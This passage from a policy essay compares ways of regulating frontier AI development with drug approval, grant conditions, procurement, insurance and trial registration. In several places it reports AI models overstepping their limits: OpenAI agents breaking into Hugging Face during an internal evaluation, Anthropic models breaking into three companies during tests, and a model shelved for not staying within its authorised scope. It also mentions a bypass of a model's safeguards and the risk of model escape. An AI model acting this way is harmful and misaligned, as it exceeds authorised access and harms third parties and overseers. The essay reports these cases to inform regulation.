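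None of this applies to a company that takes no federal money. The policy "strongly" encourages such a company to set up equivalent oversight and warns that failing to do so may affect its eligibility for federal money later. In a footnote, the government concedes that stopping all such research would take a new statute and says a working group will look into it. The footnote appeared more than eight months after the deadline for the strategy. The policy does not cover purely computational work, including AI models that design new biological agents, unless the work involves a listed foreign country, institution or person.

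### Private money and public money in AI

Grant conditions could bind little of the work on frontier AI. In the spring of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects that year, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. The federal government's unclassified AI research came to roughly $3 billion a year in the mid-2020s, according to its budget reports, or about 1/240 as much. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the companies' money goes to buildings and chips that also serve ordinary cloud customers. But even if only a tenth of the companies' spending went to AI research, they would still outspend the government by about 24 to one.

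In 1976, NIH paid for most of the research it wanted to control. A condition on federal AI grants today, however, would mostly bind universities, which cannot afford to train frontier models. The hardware for a single 90-day run at the American threshold would cost a sixth to a third of the yearly federal total.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The state also buys AI, and in the largest dispute so far over the terms, the government wanted fewer restrictions. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic that autumn to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude, and Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and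 on mass surveillance of Americans.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even if unrelated to the military.

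The contract alone gave the Pentagon little leverage. It was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1% of the $14 billion annual revenue rate Anthropic had just reported. The ban on contractors was a far bigger threat. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business (CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*), but it did not give way.

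The courts have disagreed over how far the government could go. In August the California court ruled that the Pentagon could choose any AI vendor, but that the wider measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. The majority held that the question depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)).

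Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the Pentagon's case that the military cannot plan around a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of a critical system. But a buyer can meet that concern by choosing another supplier, and the California court objected to the measures that went further. The government told the same court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely.

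A later government could use the same purchasing power to demand more safety testing. Courts can enforce contract terms, unlike the voluntary White House Accord that six companies signed in September 2026. But a developer can meet a buyer's terms with a separate product. Anthropic, for example, supplied the Pentagon with Claude Gov, a version with its own usage policy, and sold everyone else the ordinary one. To affect training, a contract would have to cover the company's conduct as a whole, as the pathogen policy does. Even then, a developer that disliked the terms could give up the sale.

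### Tax breaks, land and chip subsidies

Tax breaks are worth much more to developers than federal contracts. More than 30 US states exempt data centre equipment from sales tax. In a state with a 6% rate, a company that buys $10 billion of chips saves $600 million. Federal law also lets companies deduct the whole cost of equipment in the first year instead of over several years. At a tax rate of 21% and a discount rate of 8%, the earlier deduction is worth about $260 million on the same purchase.

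Virginia already makes its exemption depend on investment and jobs, and could also require companies to declare large training runs. A company could avoid that requirement by building in a state without one. Congress could prevent this by attaching the condition to the federal deduction, but a developer could still pay the extra tax and keep its training private. For a run worth billions, $260 million in extra tax might not be enough to make the developer declare it.

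Leases of public land have come closest to imposing a condition on AI models themselves. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal sites for AI data centres, on terms that included security standards and assessments of the national security implications of models developed there. President Trump revoked the order that July, before anyone had built a data centre under it, but continued to offer federal sites. Developers can also easily build elsewhere, since most data centres stand on private property. Federal sites are more attractive when they come with a quick connection to electricity, which is often harder to get than land.

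The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories. Recipients had to agree not to expand advanced chipmaking in China for ten years, or risk having to repay the money. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all accepted. The condition covers conduct far from the subsidised factory, much as the NIH Guidelines cover experiments that NIH doesn't fund. But it binds only chipmakers. Nvidia owns no chip factories, and AI developers got nothing from this fund that the government could take back. A future subsidy could require factories to make AI chips only with location checks built in, but most of the original money has already gone to recipients.

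### Lenders, insurers and shareholders

In the 1950s American utilities were reluctant to build nuclear reactors because insurers would cover only $60 million of damage per reactor, far less than a bad accident could cost. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped the industry's liability and added $500 million of government cover. The insurers' limit had held the industry back because utilities feared the liability, and it stopped doing so when the government took on most of the risk.

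Insurance can also act as a condition on private medical research in Europe. EU law requires arrangements to compensate people injured in clinical trials, and in Germany a sponsor must have insurance before a trial can start. Because the law makes this insurance compulsory, an insurer that finds a trial too dangerous can stop it by refusing cover, whoever is funding it.

No law requires insurance for training AI models, and insurers have begun to withdraw cover without slowing developers down. Standard wording that lets American insurers exclude claims over generative AI from general liability policies came into use in January 2026. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for AI risks. Anthropic had agreed the month before to pay five times as much, $1.5 billion, to settle authors' copyright claims. Developers with that much investors'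 money can pay for at least their smaller mistakes without insurance. A law requiring cover for catastrophic harm would let insurers stop a developer by refusing to cover it, but they have little data for pricing such harm and might refuse everyone.

Lenders have more influence over data centres than over models. Many large banks follow the Equator Principles, which tie loans for big projects to environmental and social standards, but these standards do not cover what a data centre's chips compute. Loan contracts commonly require borrowers to obey the law, so a lender might be able to demand early repayment from a developer that broke a training rule. This would add to the penalty for breaking existing rules, but lenders would have no reason to create new ones. The richest developers can also pay for much of their construction from their own income.

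Stock-market disclosure rules are similarly limited because they protect investors. Listed American companies must tell investors about material risks, and since 2023 they have had four business days to report a cyberattack once they judge it material, but they may not have to disclose a danger that falls on other people. In 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission brought its first cases over "AI washing" and fined two investment firms a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. Shareholders who learn of a danger may also lack the votes to act on it. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin control about half of Alphabet's.

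OpenAI is the one clear case of a frontier developer accepting safety conditions to get investors' money. It began as a charity, and in 2025 it wanted to turn its commercial arm into a more conventional company. A $40 billion funding round led by SoftBank could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, could have gone to court to block the change. In October 2025 they agreed not to object after OpenAI accepted conditions, including that a safety committee of the charity's board can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk limits.

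OpenAI needed the consent of the attorneys general by a deadline, so they did not have to find a breach or calculate a fine. But the committee is made up of OpenAI's own directors, and its clearest power is over release, which comes after training. The attorneys general could withhold consent only because OpenAI had started as a charity. Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic did not, so no state official could demand the same of them.

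## Regulators that refuse data, and approval before release

No company may sell a new drug in the United States without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This gives the FDA the kind of leverage over every drug company that the attorneys general had over OpenAI. The FDA bases its decision on evidence that the company gathers, and it can refuse to count evidence gathered in breach of its rules. A company that hopes to sell a drug in ten years therefore has a reason to follow those rules now, even in a private laboratory that an inspector may never visit.

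### How approval reaches back to the first experiment

In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 Americans. Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could normally start selling the drug.

In September 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was thin and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. By the end of 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application a few months later.

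Kelsey kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies, but patients still received it because the law let companies hand out unapproved drugs for testing with little supervision. Richardson-Merrell had sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors, who gave them to nearly 20,000 people, and some of the women had babies with the birth defects the drug caused. In 1962 Congress required companies to get the FDA's approval before selling a drug, whereas previously they could go ahead if the agency did not object. It also put drug trials under the agency's control.

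A company now goes through four stages, and the FDA can stop it at each one:

1. **Laboratory and animal studies.** Part 58 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets standards of "good laboratory practice". Each study needs a written protocol, a named director and preserved raw data. A quality assurance unit, separate from the scientists doing the study, checks their work.
2. **Permission to begin human trials.** Under Part 312, the company files its animal results, manufacturing details and trial plan. It may start after 30 days unless the FDA imposes a "clinical hold", for example because the trial would expose people to an unreasonable risk.
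3. **The trials.** An ethics committee must approve them and participants must consent. The company has seven days to report an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused. The FDA can impose a hold at any point.
4. **Approval.** The FDA examines the data, inspects some of the places that produced it, and decides whether the company may sell the drug.

Under Part 58, the FDA will not consider a study in support of an application if the laboratory refuses to let inspectors in. The company may still have to submit the results, so a badly run study can count against a drug but not for it. The FDA can also disqualify a laboratory if its breaches made its studies unreliable and milder measures would not be enough. Disqualification casts doubt on every application that relied on the laboratory. Doctors who repeatedly or deliberately break the rules when running trials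 can lose the right to receive experimental drugs.

The FDA's power to refuse data lets it enforce standards even in trials that American law cannot reach. A company may test a drug in another country without the FDA's permission. But if it wants the agency to accept the results as evidence, the trial must have met recognised standards of conduct, and the FDA must be able to inspect it.

When a regulator refuses trial data, the company loses sales because its patent keeps running while it repeats the work. If a trial cost $20 million and the drug would sell $1 billion a year under patent, a two-year repeat would lose the company $2 billion in protected sales, a hundred times what the trial cost. The threat of such a loss helps make up for infrequent inspections. The health department's inspector general estimated in 2007 that the FDA had inspected only about 1% of trial sites over the previous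 several years, although the agency concentrates on the sites that matter most to an approval.

### Industrial Bio-Test

The laboratory standards exist because Industrial Bio-Test, a laboratory in Northbrook, Illinois, faked its results. At its height it did more than a third of American toxicology testing, for makers of drugs, pesticides and household chemicals. In 1976 Adrian Gross, an FDA pathologist, noticed problems in its rat study of Naprosyn, an arthritis drug, and went to look at the laboratory's records.

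Keith Schneider's *Faking It* (The Amicus Journal, 1983) describes a laboratory room that staff called "the Swamp", where a faulty watering system soaked the cages and animals died in large numbers. Technicians wrote "TBD/TDA" in their notes for animals too badly decomposed to examine. The laboratory reported results for some of these studies as if nothing had gone wrong. Government auditors later judged 618 of 867 studies (71%) invalid. A jury convicted three former managers of fraud in 1983.

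Without waiting for that verdict, the regulators could stop relying on the studies and tell the manufacturers to replace them at their own expense. But the fraud had gone on for years before Gross found it, and most of the products stayed on sale while companies repeated the tests. The FDA had been accepting summaries from a laboratory that was paid by its clients and that nobody inspected. It responded with the 1978 rules on raw data, quality assurance and inspection.

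The FDA still refuses data from whole laboratories. In June 2024 it told makers of generic drugs that it would not accept studies by Synapse Labs, an Indian company many of them had paid to show that their copies worked like the original medicines. The makers had to repeat the studies elsewhere. Copies already on the market kept their approval but lost the rating that lets American pharmacists substitute them automatically, so the decision penalized companies for using Synapse even if they had done nothing wrong themselves.

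### Pesticide tests on people

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which approves pesticides, took longer to decide how to handle data from unethical research. When the EPA sets a safe dose from animal tests, it usually divides the highest harmless dose by 10 because people may be more sensitive than animals, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others. If the highest dose that is harmless to rats is 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight, the limit for people is 0.01. If a company shows that the same dose is harmless to people, it can argue for dropping the first factor, which would raise the limit to 0.1.

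After Congress tightened pesticide limits in 1996 to protect children, several companies paid volunteers to swallow pesticides. The EPA announced in 2001 that it would temporarily not consider such studies. A federal court set that policy aside in 2003 because the agency had not followed the procedure for making a rule. Congress then ordered the EPA to write one, which it issued in 2006 as part of 40 CFR Part 26.

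Companies that plan to dose people in a study to support a pesticide's approval must now send the EPA their protocol beforehand, get an ethics committee's approval and obtain consent. The EPA may not rely on a study that deliberately exposed children or pregnant or nursing women. It also rejects older studies if there is clear and convincing evidence that they were fundamentally unethical, or seriously deficient by the standards of their time. The agency may use a study it would otherwise reject only if the study supports a stricter limit.

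Unlike the Common Rule, Part 26 binds companies that pay for their own research. It applies if a company intends to submit the results, and the companies ran these tests for that purpose.

### Research that never seeks approval

A regulator can refuse data only if companies submit it. Cigarette makers studied nicotine in their own laboratories for decades, and they did not need approval to sell cigarettes. The public learned much of what they had found from leaked papers and lawsuits in the 1990s, and Congress did not give the FDA authority over tobacco until 2009.

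People who do want approval eventually may also take the risk. In 2016 William Halford, a professor at Southern Illinois University, tested a herpes vaccine on about 20 people on the Caribbean island of St Kitts, without the FDA's permission or an ethics committee's oversight. Kaiser Health News exposed the trial the following year. The FDA could have refused to count Halford's results, but he had already injected the participants.

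The lever is therefore strongest where the researcher's gain comes almost entirely from sales in one large market, and where the danger arises after approval, or at least after the company has begun keeping records for approval. AI developers also want to sell their products, and governments have begun to introduce controls on release.

### Release rules in Brussels, Beijing and Washington

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, or appoint experts to do so, using the developer's interface or the source code. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of turnover.

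The Commission's powers mostly apply once a model is on the market. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice on safety promised to send the Commission a report on a model's risks before release, but they do not have to wait for a reply. Meta declined to sign the code.

China's system for approving AI releases is the strictest in force and the closest to the FDA's. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a chatbot or similar service capable of influencing opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register the service with the authorities, who had accepted several hundred registrations by 2025. The rules exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public, including those that use it only internally.

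The United States has a voluntary arrangement. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, with the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then offer the government access for up to 30 days before they give such a model to other trusted partners. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), nothing in the section on this arrangement authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for developing or releasing a model.

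OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models went through an early version of this review. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a limited preview of about two weeks, which OpenAI adopted at the administration's request. Only a small group of government-approved partners had access while the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the models further. A White House official said the government had given no formal approval, because "no such permission is required or granted". *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) lists three issues that were still unresolved in late July: the review process, the definition of a frontier model, and whether the scheme was really voluntary.

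### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Developers had reason to doubt that it was. On 12 June, ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department used a different power against Anthropic. It issued an export control directive ordering the company to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States.

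Although the order did not bar Americans from using the models, Anthropic concluded that it had to switch both off for all customers to be sure of complying (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026)). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day, after 19 days without it (The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*).

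Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that somebody had found a way round Fable's safeguards, reviewed a demonstration, and judged that it exposed a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. This account comes from the company that lost the sales, and the government has not published its evidence. If the account is right, the model had already gone through weeks of testing that involved the US government. That testing was voluntary and did not give Anthropic the protection that a drug company gets from FDA approval. A drug company can expect to keep its approval unless new evidence appears, and it can demand a hearing before the FDA withdraws it.

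The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* treats the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls. The directive was also the only American measure of 2026 to interfere directly with a developer's internal use of its models, since it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so a rule about foreigners can apply inside a company's offices. Such a rule would not stop American staff from using a dangerous model.

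### Bills that would let the government block a model

Several proposals would replace this improvisation with a statute. They differ most in whether the developer must wait for a reviewer or can proceed unless the government stops it.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again after substantial modifications, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk. They would also have to provide information about the model's training and safety tests. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

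Anthropic's draft bill, which it has circulated in Congress, would leave it to the government to stop a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that outside evaluators would regularly review the largest developers and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model.

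The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and issue a provisional order after a preliminary finding (Rep. Trahan's office (2026)).

| | American AI Security Act | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may block | The NSA, through recommendations that the developer must generally carry out first | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The Commerce Secretary | The Homeland Security Department |
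| Test | Dangerous cyber, chemical, biological or radiological abilities | Danger, in the near future, of losses above $1 billion or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape | Imminent catastrophic risk | A serious incident that the law covers |
| If the reviewer is late | The developer may release after 30 days, or 60 with an extension | Release does not wait for a review | Release does not wait for an emergency order | Release does not wait for a review |
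| Use inside the company | The review is tied to release | A judge could halt use as well as release | Covered, as is development | Only for systems also offered to others |

The American AI Security Act's rule for late reviews resembles the 1938 drug law, which let a new drug go on sale if the FDA did not object in time. The rule's effect would depend on the NSA's staffing. If five developers each submitted six new or substantially modified models a year, the NSA would have 30 reviews a year. At 30 days each, two or three would be open at any time, or about five if the NSA always used the extension.

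That is manageable for a well-staffed office, but a small one would run out of time and dangerous models would pass unexamined. Kelsey avoided this problem by declaring an application incomplete. Commerce's regulations could give the NSA a similar power by starting the review period only when the developer has submitted everything required.

Without such a deadline, reviewers would tend to delay, because they would be blamed for approving a harmful model but not for holding up a useful one. If a new model would bring in $10 billion a year, each 60-day wait would cost its developer about $1.6 billion. Starting in 1992, Congress reduced the FDA's delays by charging drug companies fees that pay for reviewers, in exchange for target dates for decisions. The agency aims to decide on most new drugs within ten or twelve months of receiving an application. That is too slow for AI models, because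 developers replace their best ones several times a year.

Anthropic's test would be hard for the government to meet, because an official would have to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was foreseeable and close. By the company's account, the evidence behind the Fable 5 order would have fallen far short. The News International notes that the draft would also bar every other agency from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use, and that the draft's author is one of the companies it would regulate. The bar on other agencies would rule out a repeat of June's directive. But the strict test has a legitimate purpose too, since a power to shut down a product that hundreds of millions of people use is easy to abuse, and the government's dispute with Anthropic over military use had begun only months earlier.

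Developers would pay the evaluators in Anthropic's scheme, though the fees could not depend on the results. Industrial Bio-Test, a laboratory that falsified safety tests, was also paid by its clients. A registry of evaluators would need the power to inspect an evaluator's raw records, strike it off, and make every developer that relied on it test again. The FDA gained that power over laboratories after the Industrial Bio-Test scandal.

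None of this was law by early December. The Republican leader, John Thune, has been negotiating a Senate bill with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar that would let the government block the release of some models and let companies challenge the decision in court (Stan 2026, *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees Commerce, wants independent audits before release (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*).

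Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take over in January, but President Trump prefers what he calls "self-policing" (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author.

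### What a developer gains without releasing

Unlike a drug, which is worth almost nothing to its maker if nobody may buy it, an AI model that nobody may buy can still be worth a great deal, because the company can use it in its own business, which is mainly building better AI.

Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, with people supervising, up from under 1% in February. These are the company's own figures, and it used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI made an equivalent claim but added that more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to step in.

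If a company spends $10 billion a year on research and an unreleased model makes that research 10% more productive, the model is worth about $1 billion a year to the company even if it has no customers.

OpenAI has also shown that an unreleased model can produce finished research. In *Sharing AI Progress in Mathematics* (October 2026), it published 722 manuscripts from such a model. Many come with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. Mathematics papers are not dangerous, but a model that can do original work in one field may be able to do it in others, and a company could keep those results private.

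In late September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI reportedly planned to reuse the model, whereas a company has few other uses for a drug the FDA refuses.

AI models can also cause harm before release. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, running partly on a prototype that OpenAI had not released. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had broken into three companies during tests that were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding. A release review would have come too late to prevent any of these incidents, just as the FDA's refusal of thalidomide came too late to protect the people who took the trial tablets.

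Some legislators responded to the Hugging Face breach with the AI Kill Switch Act, which would not have covered it. The bill applies to systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents inside structured testing (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). By contrast, a coalition wrote to Senate leaders in September asking that models be examined before companies deploy them "both internally and externally" (letter published by ARI, 2026). The FRONTIER Act's emergency order would also cover internal use (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026), but the Secretary would first have to learn that a company was doing something dangerous with a model no one outside it had seen.

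| Question | Approval of drugs | Approval of AI releases |
|---|---|---|
| Does the research need the thing? | Yes, since the company earns almost nothing without sales | Needed for revenue, but not for using the model |
| Do few hands hold it? | One agency for each market, and the American market is the largest | The same, although a developer can skip a smaller market |
| Can a breach be seen? | Unapproved sale is public, and trials leave records at many hospitals | Release is public, but internal use is not |
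| Can the holder refuse, and will it? | The FDA has refused drugs for decades | China's authorities can, the Commission acts mainly after release, and American review is voluntary |
| Can the researcher find a substitute? | Sale abroad, if other regulators approve | Internal use, or publishing the weights |

Release approval still has force because developers need income from sales. They spend tens of billions of dollars on chips and data centres, using money from investors who hope for later sales, and a developer that could never release anything would soon lose that funding. But a company waiting two months for a reviewer can keep using the model internally, where it would be stronger than the models its customers have, so the reviewer would control the model's income much more than its risk.

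A developer can also choose not to release in one market. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Drug companies rarely give up the United States, which accounts for close to half of the world's spending on medicines.

### Making release depend on training records

A release rule could do more if it copied both the FDA's approval of products and its refusal of data. The reviewer would examine the finished model and how the developer trained it, and would refuse to consider a model whose records were missing or false. A developer hoping to sell the model would then have to follow the rules during training, even with no inspector present.

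In the United States, the proposed American AI Security Act would require developers to hand over information about training. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require them to give the Energy Department details of training and model architecture on request. According to the text on Congress.wiki, it would forbid release by anyone who does not comply, with fines of at least $1 million a day. As described, neither bill sets a standard for keeping the records, which the FDA also lacked before the Industrial Bio-Test case.

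China already links the release of AI systems to their training data. Under a 2024 technical standard that guides its security assessments, developers should not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. The standard is largely meant for censorship, but the method would work for other purposes.

For a rule on safety, the records might include:

- a plan filed before training begins, as the EPA requires for pesticide studies on people, stating the expected size of the run and the safety tests to come;
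- a log of the chips and hours used, which the reviewer could compare with cloud providers' invoices;
- the sources of the training data, and what the developer filtered out;
- copies of the model saved at intervals during training;
- the results of every safety test, including the failures;
- a log of internal uses and incidents before release.

The saved copies would be equivalent to a laboratory's raw data, because a reviewer could run its own tests on the model as it was at each stage. Storage would cost little. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so a hundred copies would cost roughly $5,000 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices.

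If the records turned out to be false, the developer might have to train the model again. At $2 per chip-hour, a 90-day run on 32,000 H100s costs about $140 million, and the company would lose three months or more to its rivals. The US Federal Trade Commission imposed a smaller version of this penalty in 2021, when it made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete the facial recognition models it had built with users' pictures without proper consent. A regulator may hesitate to do the same to a model that cost a billion dollars. It could first repeat the missing tests on saved copies of the model, and require retraining only if the developer had not kept any.

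The rule could also cover some models that the developer never releases. If an unreleased model wrote training data for a new model, or did much of the research behind it, the regulator could require the new model's application to include the older model's records. The rule would then miss only developers that never release any descendant of the unreleased model, and those that cause harm before applying.

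The FDA's experience suggests that a developer should not benefit from a safety test that broke the rules, but that the reviewer should be free to act on any danger the test revealed. Otherwise a company could get a worrying result thrown out by admitting that it had run the test badly. Developers would also need fair treatment for models they trained before the rule. The EPA judges older studies by the standards of their time, and that approach would work here if the exemption covered only models already trained by a fixed date.

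### Objections to an "FDA for AI"

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a standard history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined approval regulation for AI in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define it as a government licence that depends at least partly on required experiments. They find that it suits frontier AI badly in several ways, and conclude that lawmakers should learn from other forms of regulation and improve testing methods first.

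**The product is hard to define.** A drug is a particular molecule at a particular dose, but a developer can change a model every week, connect it to new tools or give it new instructions, and each change may alter what the model can do. The American AI Security Act would need a workable definition of "substantial modifications", such as a set amount of further training or a set gain on a test of dangerous abilities.

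One objection to approval before release is that nobody knows how likely a model is to cause serious harm. A drug trial compares patients who took the drug with patients who did not. There is no such trial for a model's escape or a new kind of weapon, and a model that passes every test may still do harm that nobody thought to test for. This objection is strong against a reviewer that certifies models as safe, but weaker against one that checks whether the developer kept its plan, ran the tests and reported the results, because documents can show whether it did. Such a reviewer could still approve a dangerous model if the developer had done all three.

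A bad drug mostly hurts the people who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it, but a model that helps someone make a contagious disease endangers people who never used it. Regulators therefore have more reason to refuse a dangerous model early, and they can rely less on withdrawing it after the first reports of harm.

**Many companies share the work.** One company may train a model, another fine-tune it, and a third build it into a product. The FDA, by contrast, deals with one applicant, who is responsible for the whole application. A release rule could make the original developer responsible for training records and each later company responsible for its own changes, but only if regulators can identify the later companies.

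Nobody can recall a model once its weights have been openly released. The FDA can ask a manufacturer to recall a batch of pills because the manufacturer knows which wholesalers bought it, and any pills the recall misses get used up or expire. Downloaded weights don't get used up or expire, and the Commission's power to request a recall would achieve little beyond taking down the official copy. A refusal works only if it comes before the first download, so the review of open weights has to finish before release. The argument for allowing a release when the reviewer is late is therefore weakest for these models.

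A developer that releases open weights also doesn't need access to the reviewing country's market. A Chinese company can publish a model online without an American agency's approval, and American users can download it the same day. The US government could forbid businesses to use such models. The administration was reportedly considering a ban in July, and a new association of more than 200 start-ups, investors and growing companies wrote to object, because many start-ups depend on models that cost less than the leading American ones (Lau and colleagues). A ban would deny the developer American customers, but it would not stop someone from using the model for a crime.

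## Journals, patents and secrecy orders

In 2005, medical journals got drug companies to disclose more than a thousand clinical trials that American law did not require them to disclose. The journals could not fine the companies or keep their products off the market, but they refused to consider for publication any trial that its sponsor had kept out of a public registry.

### Trial registration

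Drug companies used to choose which of their trials doctors heard about. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, alleging that it had hidden unfavourable trials of the antidepressant Paxil in children. Selective publication can make a useless drug look good. If a company runs 20 trials of such a drug, each with a 5% chance of a favourable result by luck, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one to publish. Zarin, Ide and colleagues add in *Issues in the Registration of Clinical Trials* that hiding results wrongs the volunteers, who agreed to take part on the understanding that the trial would inform medicine.

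A registry lets readers see trials that never reached a journal. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose members included *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that its journals would consider a trial only if its sponsor had registered it. Sponsors had to register new trials before enrolling the first patient, and trials already under way by 13 September 2005.

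Entries in the US government's trial registry rose by 73%, from 13,153 before the deadline to 22,714 after it, according to *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005).

| Type of study and who registered it | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials of a treatment: federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 |
| Trials of a treatment: companies | 2,064 | 4,734 |
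| Trials of a treatment: universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 |
| Studies that only observe patients | 2,128 | 3,359 |
| Total | 13,153 | 22,714 |

The pattern of the increase suggests that the journals caused it, although other pressures were also pushing companies towards openness in 2005. Registrations spiked in the weeks around the deadline. A 1997 law already required companies to register trials that tested drugs for serious conditions under the FDA's procedure for experimental drugs. The law did not cover company studies outside that procedure, yet registrations of those studies rose from 77 to 1,348. By October, all 20 of the largest drug companies by American sales were registering trials.

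The companies cared because doctors decide what to prescribe partly from what they read in journals. Merck bought most of the more than 900,000 reprints that the *New England Journal of Medicine* sold of its paper on a major trial of Vioxx, a painkiller Merck later withdrew because it raised the risk of heart attacks. A sponsor had to decide whether to register before it knew how the trial would turn out, and registering took little more than the time to fill in a form. The editors had also acted together, so a company could not take its paper to another leading journal instead.

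Some companies revealed very little when they registered trials. In May, Merck had left the drug unidentified in 120 of its 132 entries. The editors then wrote in a second statement, ICMJE (2005), that they would treat an entry with missing fields or uninformative terms as inadequate. By October only one of Merck's 184 entries left the drug unidentified, but 48 of GlaxoSmithKline's 232 did. Companies also left the main outcome blank in 24% of the trials they registered that summer, and Novartis filled it in for only 8 of 239. A sponsor that has not declared its main outcome can later pick whichever result looks best.

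In 2007 Congress required sponsors to register most drug trials and post the results, with fines of up to $10,000 a day for violations. Researchers at Oxford found in 2020 that sponsors had posted only 41% of due results on time, and the FDA had not yet fined anyone. The journals had needed no inspectors or court cases to enforce registration, because authors brought their papers to them.

### The bird flu papers

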